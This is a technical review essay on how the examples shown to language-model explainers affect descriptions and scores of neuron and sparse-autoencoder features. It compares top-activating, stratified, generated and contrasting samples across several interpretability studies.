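Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that was explained more accurately from a sample of the whole activation distribution than from its top examples alone. Given the top examples, the explainer wrote that the feature responds to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given the wider sample, it wrote a longer explanation that added zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy. The longer explanation had an accuracy of 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.80 for the narrower one.

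The other feature responds to food. The explainer described food and events with food, often with leftovers, when it was given top examples, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. When it was given examples from the whole distribution, it described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. This explanation scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely better than guessing. Wider samples gave better scores on average, but Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that these samples can lead to explanations too broad to mean anything.

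This is a serious objection, but in the food example most of the weaker activating texts did fit the food explanation. The standard test for these comparisons had 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. The scorer's accuracy was 0.89, so it must have correctly identified at least 78 of the activating texts, including at least 68 of the 90 below the top decile. The explainer did not find what the weaker texts had in common when it was given them mixed together.

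A better explainer might notice this, but Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, though they hadn't tuned their prompts for Claude. It may be simpler to write one explanation from each kind of sample and keep whichever scores higher on all ten deciles. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations for a million features costs only $200, so most of the extra expense would be in scoring.

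For other features, the weak activations are less uniform. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's maximum activations commonly have a clear focus and its lower ones are noisier. One feature's strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. Another feature fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle. At lower levels it also fires on "shuttle" outside the context of space, and on "enterprise" in the name of the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise*, which shares its name with one of the shuttles. An explainer that read all these examples might well write something vague. But the weak activations are not random either, and the explanation "the Space Shuttle" would leave out the feature's response to an aircraft carrier.

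### Stratified examples in current use

Both ways of choosing examples remain in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives its explainer the ten highest-activating sentences for each feature, which it calls standard, and cites the compute required as one reason for the number. Some of its features have fewer than ten activating sentences, so the explainer sees them all and the choice of method makes no difference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes N2G, another explanation method, as using up to 16 random nonzero activations. EleutherAI's sampling from ten deciles shows the explainer both weak and strong activations, but the explainer may still fail to describe the weak ones, as the food feature shows. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* therefore overstates the benefit when it says this sampling ensures that explanations capture both.

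DECODE, a system Kim and colleagues built for finding faulty explanations, gives stratified examples to people as well as to a language model. It covers 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, Kim and colleagues divided the activating examples into four quantiles by activation strength and took five from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation from these 20 examples. Two other explanations, by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came from Neuronpedia and used different inputs, so comparing the three doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling method.

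Three interpretability researchers then judged the explanations against the 20 examples. A feature counted as well explained only if its explanations matched the pattern across all its examples, including weak ones, and distinguished them from non-activating text. Each researcher fully labelled about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended these labels to the rest. Overall, 45% to 51% of features were well explained. Another 43% to 46% had "noisy activation", meaning their examples had no coherent pattern.

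The figure for noise is uncertain. Only 18% to 24% of the features that the researchers labelled by hand were noisy, though the system had picked many of those features because they were hard to classify. The classifier's labels also agreed poorly with a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from Claude. The classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the labels assigned by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65.

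When Kim and colleagues labelled features from automatic scores alone, they identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58% as well explained. Using the three researchers' labels, including those that the classifier extended, they identified 67% to 87%. People who read examples from the whole range apparently noticed incoherence that the scores didn't reflect.

Advocates of top examples could read the same result differently, because a feature with a clear meaning at high activations and a mixture at low ones might look incoherent in a sample with only five examples from the strongest quarter. Kim and colleagues blame the SAE for noisy features and recommend retraining it, but they didn't check whether the top examples alone would have shown a pattern. Readers can also easily miss a pattern. In one of the paper's cases, a researcher looked for the concept "missing"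 in a feature's examples, found few matches and rejected the explanations, then reversed the decision after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

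## The case for describing different activation levels separately

Sampling from every level of activation can lead to a vague explanation when no single description fits all the levels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, show a unit in a vision network that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks, each in a different range of activation. An explainer given only the top images would probably describe one of these and miss the others, while an explainer given images from every level would have to find something they all have in common. No choice of sample solves this problem if the explanation has to be one sentence, so some researchers describe each level separately.

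### Five ranges, five formulas

Compositional Explanations, a method Mu and Andreas published in 2020, describes a vision unit with a logical formula of concepts, such as "water AND NOT blue". It normally uses only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended it to the whole range.

A vision unit has a separate activation at each position in an image. La Rosa and colleagues record these activations on images whose contents people have outlined and labelled. They then sort the nonzero activations into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby values together, and each group's lowest and highest values define a range. Unlike deciles, these ranges can hold very different numbers of activations. They chose these ranges because a cut at a fixed percentile can split the activations for one concept between two groups, and the search for concepts may then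 miss that concept.

For each range, the method looks for the formula of three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best matches the positions where the activation falls in that range. The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = (positions in both the range and the formula) / (positions in either)

If 1,000 positions are in the range, 2,000 show a street and 300 meet both conditions, the formula "street" scores 300/2,700, or 0.11. The search starts with the best single concepts and extends the most promising ones. It first estimates the highest score each formula could reach, then computes the real score only for the formulas most likely to score highest. For the top 0.5% of activations, this cut the number of scores computed per unit from about 39,700 to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes. This made it practical to run five searches per unit.

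The main experiment covered the last layer of ResNet18, a network trained to recognise scenes.

| Range | Units with a default label | Share of activations the formula covers | Predictions changed by masking the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 93% | 54% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 49% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 33% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0% | 22% | 13.8% |

A default label is a formula such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". La Rosa and colleagues found default labels at every activation level in untrained networks, so they interpret these labels as a sign that the unit isn't responding to anything specific. Default labels cover many activations because they cover much of every image, and this raises the method's average IoU. The average was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Compositional Explanations. The weakest range scored 0.27 and the strongest only 0.09, so most of the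 improvement came from the ranges with the least meaningful labels. Even in the strongest range, the formula left out 78% of the activations it was supposed to describe.

For the last column, La Rosa and colleagues masked one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. They conclude that the network uses the full spectrum of activations, which seems right, but it doesn't follow that each range has its own meaning. Masking the weakest range changed almost 10% of predictions, although nearly all its labels were the kind an untrained network produces. The ranges also differ in size, and the test doesn't compare masking each one with masking an equal number of randomly chosen activations. Masking the top 0.5% alone had nearly the same effect as masking the entire strongest range, which contains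 it, so the very strongest activations probably account for most of that range's effect.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the five ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. An increase is expected, because five formulas have more chances to include an unrelated concept than one does. If each formula independently had a 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, then 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of units would have at least one mixed formula. The 85% figure therefore doesn't separate variety between ranges from variety within them.

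Other units change gradually. One responds to streets in several activation ranges, and the settings become more specific as the activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues call this pattern progressive specialization. One sentence with a qualification would probably be enough to describe such a unit, whereas the unit for windmills and closets needs several.

### Ranges for known concepts

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from the concepts instead of the activations. Their method, NeuronLens, needs texts that people have already sorted into classes, such as news stories about sports or business. For each class, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations on all the texts in the class, including those that activate the neuron weakly. The neuron's range for that concept is

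[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

Haider and colleagues set τ to 2.5, which covers about 99% of a normal distribution. They found that activations within a class were close to normal for nearly every neuron in a small Llama model.

To test the ranges, they tried to make a model fail on one class without affecting its accuracy on the others. In one condition, they set the selected neurons to zero on every text. In the other, they set each neuron to zero only when its activation was in the range for the target class. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes.

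| Model | What they set to zero | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Whole neurons | 81 | 15 |
| GPT-2 | Activations in range | 78 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Whole neurons | 99 | 91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Activations in range | 99 | 66 |

In both models, intervening on ranges damaged the other classes less than intervening on whole neurons did, while doing almost the same damage to the target class. Llama's general language ability also suffered less. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 12.2 with whole neurons but only to 7.9 with ranges. This is good evidence that activation strength carries information about the concept. But in Llama, an intervention aimed at one class still ruined performance on most of the others.

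Overlap between the ranges is a likely reason. Suppose a neuron's activations on two classes have equal standard deviations and means two standard deviations apart. With τ = 2.5, the range for the first class also contains 69% of the activations for the second. This share falls to 7% only when the means are four standard deviations apart. A plot of two such classes might show clearly separate peaks, even though a range wide enough to describe one class would include much of the other.

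The strongest activations within a class were not always the most typical. For a neuron that Haider and colleagues associate with science and technology, texts near the mean activation were about microprocessors, while texts near the upper limit mixed technology with business, such as a story about Wi-Fi subscription plans. This supports describing the middle of a range as well as the top. But NeuronLens can only assign ranges to concepts that someone has already listed and labelled, so it can't reveal that a neuron also responds to a concept missing from the list.

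### Splitting a neuron by its weights

Dividing a neuron's activations into ranges cannot separate two unrelated meanings if the neuron activates equally strongly for both. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, avoid this problem by dividing the neuron's weights instead.

Their method, ROTATE, compares a neuron's weights w with the model's vocabulary. Multiplying w by the matrix U, which the model uses to turn its internal state into predictions, gives one number for each token. Avrahamy and colleagues noticed that neurons known to encode a single concept tend to give a few tokens extreme values and leave the rest near the average. Kurtosis is a statistic that measures this, so ROTATE looks for a direction v that has high kurtosis but stays close to w. It does so by minimising

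1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + Kurt(vU))

The first two terms penalise moving away from w, the last rewards kurtosis, and λ sets the balance between them. The resulting direction is a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stand out in that channel and searches again, 50 times for each set of weights. The search needs no text, but to describe a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues show a language model the channel's top 50 tokens and its top-activating examples.

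The channels seem to separate different causes of a neuron's activity. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's weights, the neuron's activation dropped to near zero on texts that matched the channel and hardly changed on other texts.

They also measured how much of the activation spectrum the channels explain. From a collection of 2 million tokens, they took 100 of the 1,000 inputs that most activated a neuron. For each input, they found the best-matching channel and showed a language model its description along with four descriptions of other neurons' channels. The model picked the right description 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for descriptions of SAE features and 20% for random guessing.

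These scores include correct guesses. If the model identifies the right description for a share k of the inputs and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/5. An accuracy of 49% to 60% therefore gives a k between 36% and 50%. By this estimate, the channels cover at most half of a neuron's top activations, whereas Avrahamy and colleagues say they cover most of them. The test also doesn't cover weak activations, because every input came from the top 1,000.

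A list of dozens of channels isn't much use as a label, so Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model merge them into two descriptions per neuron, one for positive and one for negative activations. They compared these with descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated from top-activating texts. Another language model read one activating text at a time and chose the description that explained it better. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, it chose the merged descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. This suggests that the top examples leave out some of what activates a neuron even slightly below its peak. But the judging model saw only texts that activated the neuron, so a description could gain from covering more things without being penalized for being too broad.

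### One main job for each sign

Positive and negative activations get separate descriptions because neurons in many current language models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two extremes may mean different things. La Rosa and colleagues studied units that can also go negative in DenseNet161, a vision network. They found default labels in 95% of the middle ranges, where activations are close to zero, but in only 5% of the ranges at either end.

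In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one meaning and gained related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and made a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of the sides in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. If so, most neurons need at most two descriptions, one for each side, and dividing each side into further levels would add little.

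The estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata acknowledges this and describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Counting such cases tends to add related meanings rather than arbitrary ones. In smaller samples that included only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. The definition of a single-meaning feature in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* involves the same choice, since it considers only texts where the activation is at least some threshold ε. Raising ε can make a feature look simpler, so a claim about how many meanings a neuron has is incomplete without the threshold.

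Like the street unit in the vision network, the *Titanic* neuron suggests that weak activations often reflect a broader version of the concept that produces strong ones. "The *Titanic*" would be too narrow a description of the neuron's whole activation distribution, but a single sentence could still cover it by saying that the neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam-age technology.

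The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), groups a neuron's activity by the circuits it takes part in, which consist of the neurons that drive it and those that use its output. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. But Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and they simulated its activity in those ranges. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Their results support short descriptions of the strongest activations but don't settle what a full description would need.

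Part of their case for setting weak activations aside is that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9% when they kept just the strongest 7.8% of neurons on each token in the parts of the model they tested. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, so the 7.8% figure doesn't hold for every model. The test also compares different neurons on the same token, so it can keep a neuron whose activation is weak compared with that neuron's activations on other tokens.

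Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, asked what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they describe a neuron that adds the name "John" when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about the writer of the Gospel of John. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. An explainer that looks only for a shared topic can therefore miss a simple explanation of why two apparently unrelated inputs activate the same neuron.

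Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is compatible with describing different activation levels separately, because a neuron that adds one concept when it fires strongly and another when it fires weakly would not count as adding two at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons for practical use partly by their top-activating passages, which again favours neurons that are easy to interpret at high activations.

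### The cost of several descriptions

Several descriptions are harder to test fairly than one. The simplest approach is to have the scorer answer "activating" if any description fits a text. Adding a description then can't lower sensitivity, but it can create false alarms. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000 and each description wrongly matches 2% of non-activating texts, independently of the others. In 1,000 texts, one description would produce about 20 false alarms on average, and two would produce about 40.

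| | Sensitivity | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Precision on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 60% | 2% | 79% | 2.9% |
| Five descriptions | 95% | 9.6% | 93% | 1.0% |

The extra descriptions raise balanced accuracy by 14 points but reduce precision by about two-thirds. A researcher who looked only at balanced accuracy would think they were a clear success.

Separate descriptions are also each based on fewer examples. Forty examples divided among five levels leave eight for each description, and eight texts can easily share a property by accident. The tests become less precise too. If an explanation has a true sensitivity of 80%, a test on 100 activating texts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, but a test on the 20 texts from one level has a standard error of 9, so differences between levels could easily be noise.

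La Rosa and colleagues recommend reading several measures together, partly because a longer formula can raise the IoU without describing the unit any better. When they increased the number of activation ranges from five to 10 or 15, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new, and the scores fell slightly. Five ranges may already be too many for a unit that changes gradually.

A more direct test would show the scorer a text and ask which of a feature's descriptions fits it. If the scorer did no better than chance, the separate descriptions would be redundant. ROTATE's matching test is similar, but its wrong answers describe other neurons, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron's own channels differ from one another.

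## How the choice of examples changes the explanation

Much of the direct evidence on which examples to show the explainer comes from two sets of experiments at EleutherAI. The first, in 2024, used SAE features of GPT-2. The second, reported in the 2025 paper by Paulo and colleagues, used features of Gemma 2 9B, a newer and larger model from Google. In both, the researchers explained the same features several times, varying which texts the explainer read, and tested every explanation in the same way.

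### Nine samples for GPT-2

In the 2024 study, EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B as both explainer and scorer and tried nine ways of choosing the examples:

- the 10, 20 or 40 texts with the highest activations
- 20 or 40 texts drawn from the top 200
- 10, 20 or 40 texts drawn at random from all activating texts
- a mixture of 20 texts from the top 200 and 20 from all activating texts

The 40 strongest texts might mislead an explainer because they leave out weak activations, and also because they may be nearly identical to one another. For a common feature, the draws from the top 200 help separate these two reasons, since 40 texts drawn this way are still strong but more varied. If a feature has only 200 activating texts, drawing from the top 200 is the same as drawing at random from all of them.

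Explanations from the top activations scored lower on both detection and fuzzing than explanations from the whole distribution. EleutherAI describes the explanations from top samples, as a group, as narrow, which suggests that the extra variety within the top 200 didn't make them broad enough. The researchers also tested explanations of three features from GPT-2's first three layers on 1,000 texts each, sorted into 20 activation intervals. Explanations from the whole distribution again worked better across the range, though three features from early layers are only an illustration.

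The fuzzing result is weaker evidence than the detection result. EleutherAI's fuzzing test used 70 texts per feature, seven from each decile, with the right tokens marked in five of the seven and the wrong tokens marked in the other two. The scorer accepted many of the correct markings but rejected almost none of the wrong ones, so the test mostly measured how many activating texts the scorer would accept, which favors broad explanations. The detection and fuzzing scores were also uncorrelated for explanations written from random samples.

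EleutherAI also points out that matching the explainer's examples to the test texts should raise scores, which would favour the random samples here.

### Three samples for Gemma

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples on more than 500 features of a 131,000-feature SAE, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer. They scored each explanation on their standard test of 200 texts, half of which activate the feature. The table gives the median scores.

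| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Sampled at random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and stratified sampling gave almost the same scores, as expected from such similar samples. Top examples scored slightly lower than stratified ones, by four points on fuzzing and two on detection. Top examples gave 85% of the improvement over a random explanation that stratified examples gave on fuzzing, and 91% on detection.

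Other choices affected the scores about as much. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median score by three points on both tests, but going from 40 to 60 didn't raise it further. Replacing an explainer of 8 billion parameters with one of 70 billion raised the median by six points on fuzzing and four on detection. Scores varied far more from one feature to another than they did with any of these choices. With stratified examples, a quarter of the explanations scored below 0.64 on detection and another quarter scored above 0.85.

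Paulo and colleagues call the improvement from wider sampling significant. The published medians support this more clearly for fuzzing than for detection. With about 500 features and a spread this wide, the difference between two medians has a standard error of roughly 0.01, if the scores are close to normally distributed and the samples are independent. The fuzzing gap is then nearly four standard errors, while the detection gap is less than two. Comparing scores feature by feature would be more precise, since every method explained the same features. But such scores also depend heavily on other choices in the procedure, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* argues, so a gap of two points might disappear with a different scorer or text.

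The embedding scores favor top examples instead, by two points, but that gap is also less than two standard errors and may be chance. If it is real, one likely reason is that embedding doesn't require a yes or no. Suppose the explanation is "buffers that protect one thing from another" and the feature fires weakly on a text about seat cushions. In detection, a careful scorer might answer no, which counts as a mistake. In embedding, the cushion text only has to be closer to the explanation than a random text, such as one about tax law, and it probably is. A narrow explanation can therefore miss many weakly activating texts in detection but still rank them correctly in embedding. Longer explanations may also be at a disadvantage in embedding, because the vector for a list of unrelated things may not be very close to any of them.

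### Accuracy in each decile

The two-point gap on detection is the net result of larger differences in opposite directions. Paulo and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for non-activating texts and for each decile of activating ones. Explanations from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts. On activating texts, accuracy fell toward the weak deciles for all three kinds of explanation, but it fell most for explanations from top examples. Wider sampling improved accuracy on the weak deciles but sometimes lowered it on the strongest.

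With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A two-point drop in accuracy can therefore come from a four-point drop in sensitivity alone, or from a ten-point drop in sensitivity combined with a six-point gain in specificity.

| Explanation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on the test | Precision on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
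| From a wide sample | 60% | 88% | 74% | 0.5% |
| From top examples | 50% | 94% | 72% | 0.8% |

The explanation from the wide sample is more accurate on the test and finds more of the activating texts. The explanation from top examples produces half as many false alarms, so a larger share of the texts it picks out activate the feature. It might therefore be preferable for searching a large body of text for good instances, while the wide-sample explanation is the better choice for learning everything that could activate the feature.

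The wider samples gave the explainer some information about the weaker activations, although not much on average. Part of the advantage in the weak deciles could come from vagueness, since a scorer with a vague explanation tends to answer yes more often. But extra yeses given at random would have moved the accuracy toward 50%, and it rose instead.

Accuracy falls toward the weak deciles whichever examples the explainer reads. EleutherAI suggests this is because weak activations are often less related to the concept the SAE has found, especially in SAEs with fewer features, and are harder to score. This would limit the accuracy of any explanation in those deciles, but it wouldn't explain why explanations from top examples lost more accuracy than the others on the same texts.

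### Buffers and leftovers

Individual features can differ from the average by far more than two or four points. Paulo and colleagues published two cases in full. Replacing top examples with examples from the whole distribution raised the "buffer" feature's scores by 15 points on fuzzing and 19 on detection, but lowered the food feature's scores by 32 points on fuzzing and 35 on detection.

The buffer explanation from top examples mentioned physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing, which are varied uses of one meaning of one word. Its detection score was 0.74, or 52 mistakes on the standard test of 200 texts. A random text is unlikely to be about a buffer, so most of the mistakes were probably on activating texts that the explanation didn't cover, which would be about half of all the activating texts. The explanation from the whole distribution, which added cushions, "buff"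 and *Buffy*, led to 14 mistakes.

The food feature's pattern seems to be in the subject of the surrounding text, whereas the buffer feature's is in the spelling of the words. "Buff" and "Buffy" have little to do with buffers in meaning, but they share their first four letters, so an explainer can find the pattern from the words alone. With food, the wider sample led the explainer to describe words near prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity. This suggests that the feature often fired on ordinary words that occur in any text, and that the passages had only their subject in common. An explainer can easily identify that subject when a text is mostly about leftovers, but when the text mentions food only in passing, it may look for a grammatical pattern in the marked words instead.

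The short examples probably made this worse. Each had only 32 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such short texts make complex patterns harder to identify. A weakly activating excerpt may have contained very little about food. But in a separate comparison, changing the length of the examples had no significant effect on scores across features in general.

If this reading is right, weaker examples help when they add something the explainer can see in the marked words, such as "Buffy", and hurt when they show the same pattern as the strong examples less obviously. Two features are too few to establish this, but sorting features by whether they fire on particular words or on a subject could help test it.

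The prompt lists activation strengths, which an explainer could use to avoid the mistake by giving more attention to the strong examples. However, including them raised the median by only one point each on fuzzing and detection. A mixed sample may work better. Only four of 40 stratified examples come from the strongest decile, whereas EleutherAI's mixture has at least 20 from the top 200. The mixture should keep the subject of food easy to see while still giving weaker uses such as "Buffy" a chance to appear.

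The medians don't show how many features resemble each case. Large gains on some features and large losses on others could produce the same small average as tiny gains on all of them. If stratified examples improved the explanation by ten points for 60% of features and worsened it by ten for the other 40%, switching every feature to stratified examples would gain only two points on average. Writing both explanations for each feature and keeping the better one would gain six. If cases like buffers and leftovers are common, choosing a method for each feature would improve explanations more than finding the best method overall.

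### Features that no sample of texts explains well

Some features get poor explanations from any sample of examples because their pattern lies in their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a small open language model, while explaining the features that the model uses to classify short biographies. The feature fired on function words and punctuation marks, in which the explainer found no pattern. After the explainer received a list of words that the feature made the model more likely to produce, including "she", "her" and "herself", it could describe the feature as promoting gendered pronouns.

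Paulo and colleagues describe a similar feature in Gemma, which makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature tends to fire where such words are likely to come next, but an explanation based on the preceding text has to cover all those contexts. The detection score for this feature was 0.6. To explain features like this one, they artificially increase the feature's activation and show the explainer which next words become more probable. They score the explanation by how much more probability a language model assigns it after text generated with the increase than after text generated without the increase.

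The method still needs example texts in which to make the change, and Paulo and colleagues take an equal number from each of five activation levels. In the 32nd layer, which they examined most closely, many features with poor text-based scores had effects that were easy to describe. A low detection score therefore does not always mean that the explainer was given the wrong examples.

### Strong examples without variety

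EleutherAI compared strong examples with a wider range of examples, while De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared different sets of strong examples in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They trained a language model to write texts that activate a given direction in another model as strongly as possible. For 512 SAE features of Qwen3.6-27B, they tested whether these texts helped an explainer as much as texts from a corpus.

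Claude Sonnet 5 explained each feature from 16 examples. One condition used the top-activating passages in a corpus of 10 million tokens, each from a different document. Another used the 16 of 64 generated texts that activated the feature most strongly. Two more conditions used 16 of the same 64 texts, chosen to differ as much as possible either in wording or in the internal activations they produced. The same model then scored each explanation by detection on 20 activating and 20 non-activating passages from a separate part of the corpus.

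| Examples shown to the explainer | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating corpus texts | 81% | 71% | 91% |
| Strongest generated texts | 68% | 38% | 99% |
| Generated texts with varied wording | 69% | 40% | 98% |
| Generated texts with varied activations | 69% | 40% | 98% |

The generated texts led to explanations that almost never matched a non-activating passage but missed more than 60% of the activating ones, probably because the texts lacked variety. On a measure that estimates how many distinct texts a set of eight contains, the generated texts scored 2.2 and the corpus texts 2.9. Choosing the most varied 16 of the 64 generated texts hardly helped. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that all 64 may illustrate a single aspect of the feature, in which case no selection from them would cover the other aspects. Weak activation doesn't explain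 the misses, since for the median feature the best of the 64 texts reached 97% of the highest activation in the corpus.

One of their features activates on reports of scientific findings. Nearly all the generated texts followed one template, in which an analysis identified "dozens" or "numerous" known compounds, and the explainer described that template. The corpus texts also included disease genes, genetic variants and a successful drug, and the explainer described verbs of discovery and research findings in general. Detection accuracy was 62% for the explanation from generated texts and 88% for the one from corpus texts.

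Top corpus texts can also share a theme by accident. For a feature that fires on "perpetuate", the corpus passages that activated it most were about harmful stereotypes and the conflict between religion and science. The explainer wrote that the word typically appears in contexts about negative conditions, stereotypes or inequality, and this explanation scored 72%. An explanation based on generated texts, which were about earthquakes and future generations, scored 88%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose this feature as one of the best cases for generated texts, so it isn't typical, but the added detail about negative conditions is the kind of mistake to be expected if the argument against top examples is right.

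Other differences between the two conditions could account for part of the 13-point gap in accuracy, but probably not for the loss of nearly half the sensitivity. The test passages came from the same kind of text as the corpus examples, which favours those examples. The corpus examples were also longer, at about 1,020 tokens per feature compared with 545 for the strongest generated examples. Claude refused to explain features more often when given generated texts, which left 456 features in that condition and 506 in the corpus condition.

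De Schamphelaere and colleagues also measured sensitivity at different activation levels. They divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum into four equal bands and took five of the 20 activating passages from each. Explanations based on generated examples were less sensitive than those based on corpus examples in every band, by 27 percentage points in the weakest, 37 and 34 in the middle two, and 29 in the strongest. The explanations based on generated examples were therefore too narrow even for strong activations.

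Explanations from the top corpus texts also matched only 37% of the passages in the weakest band, compared with 71% overall. This agrees with the fall toward the weak deciles on Gemma. The 71% may overstate sensitivity across all activating texts, because most of a feature's activations are usually weak. If 80% of a feature's activating texts were in the weakest band, and the explanation matched 37% of those and 80% of the rest, its sensitivity across all of them would be about 46%. The experiment had no condition with examples from every level, so it does not show whether including weaker examples would have raised the 37%.

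### Adding images that do not activate the feature

An explainer can also learn from examples on which a feature is inactive. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested this with SAE features of two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They first gave a language model the images with the highest activations, overlaid with colours to show where the feature was active. In another condition, they added the "bottom" images, those with the lowest activations.

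The language model then received two new images and had to choose the one that activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. Gu and colleagues made the task difficult by choosing pairs that were very similar overall but differed sharply in the feature's activation. They used 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset.

| Dataset | DINOv3, top only | DINOv3, top and bottom | SigLIP 2, top only | SigLIP 2, top and bottom |
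|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (birds) | 66.3% | 73.0% | 61.0% | 67.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 64.3% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 73.2% | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet (general) | 74.7% | 76.9% | 71.8% | 73.5% |

Adding bottom images improved accuracy in all eight cases, by four to seven points on birds and cars and by about two on ImageNet. This difference makes sense because the top and bottom images in a collection of bird photographs all contain a bird. The bottom images therefore rule out "bird" as an explanation for a feature, which leaves fewer properties to consider. In a general collection, the subject alone is more likely to distinguish the top images.

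These results support showing contrasting examples, but they aren't evidence for sampling weak activations. A sparse feature is inactive on most images, so it doesn't fire at all on the images with the lowest activations. The test also required the more strongly activating image in each pair to be above the 85th percentile for the feature, so it couldn't measure how well an explanation covers weak activations. But the strongest examples may share a property unrelated to the feature, and bottom images address this problem, which stratified sampling is also meant to correct.

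In the main experiment, the language model compared the test images directly with the example images. Gu and colleagues also tested written explanations on 200 features from NABirds. A sentence based on the top images alone led to the right choice 62.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a sentence based on both top and bottom images. Most of the benefit of adding bottom images therefore remains when the explainer has to describe the feature in words.

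Bottom images can't separate properties that nearly always occur together. For one feature, the top and bottom images suggested pale tail feathers, a certain tail position or a bird in flight. Gu and colleagues increased the feature's activation inside the vision model and turned the result back into an image, in which the tail was whiter. Adding such reconstructions to the top and bottom images raised accuracy in seven of the eight cases, by up to 1.8 points. The written explanations scored about the same with the reconstructions (67.1%) as without them (67.3%).

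## How the choice of test examples decides which explanation wins

One explanation can score higher than another on a test made only of strong activations but lower on a test that includes weak ones, even if the scorer judges every text in the same way.

### A narrow explanation against a broad one

In an invented example, a feature fires on 1 text in 1,000 and a researcher has two explanations for it, one narrow and one broad. The scorer correctly rejects 98% of non-activating texts when given the narrow explanation and 92% when given the broad one. The table shows each explanation's sensitivity in every decile, where decile 10 holds the strongest activations.

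| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
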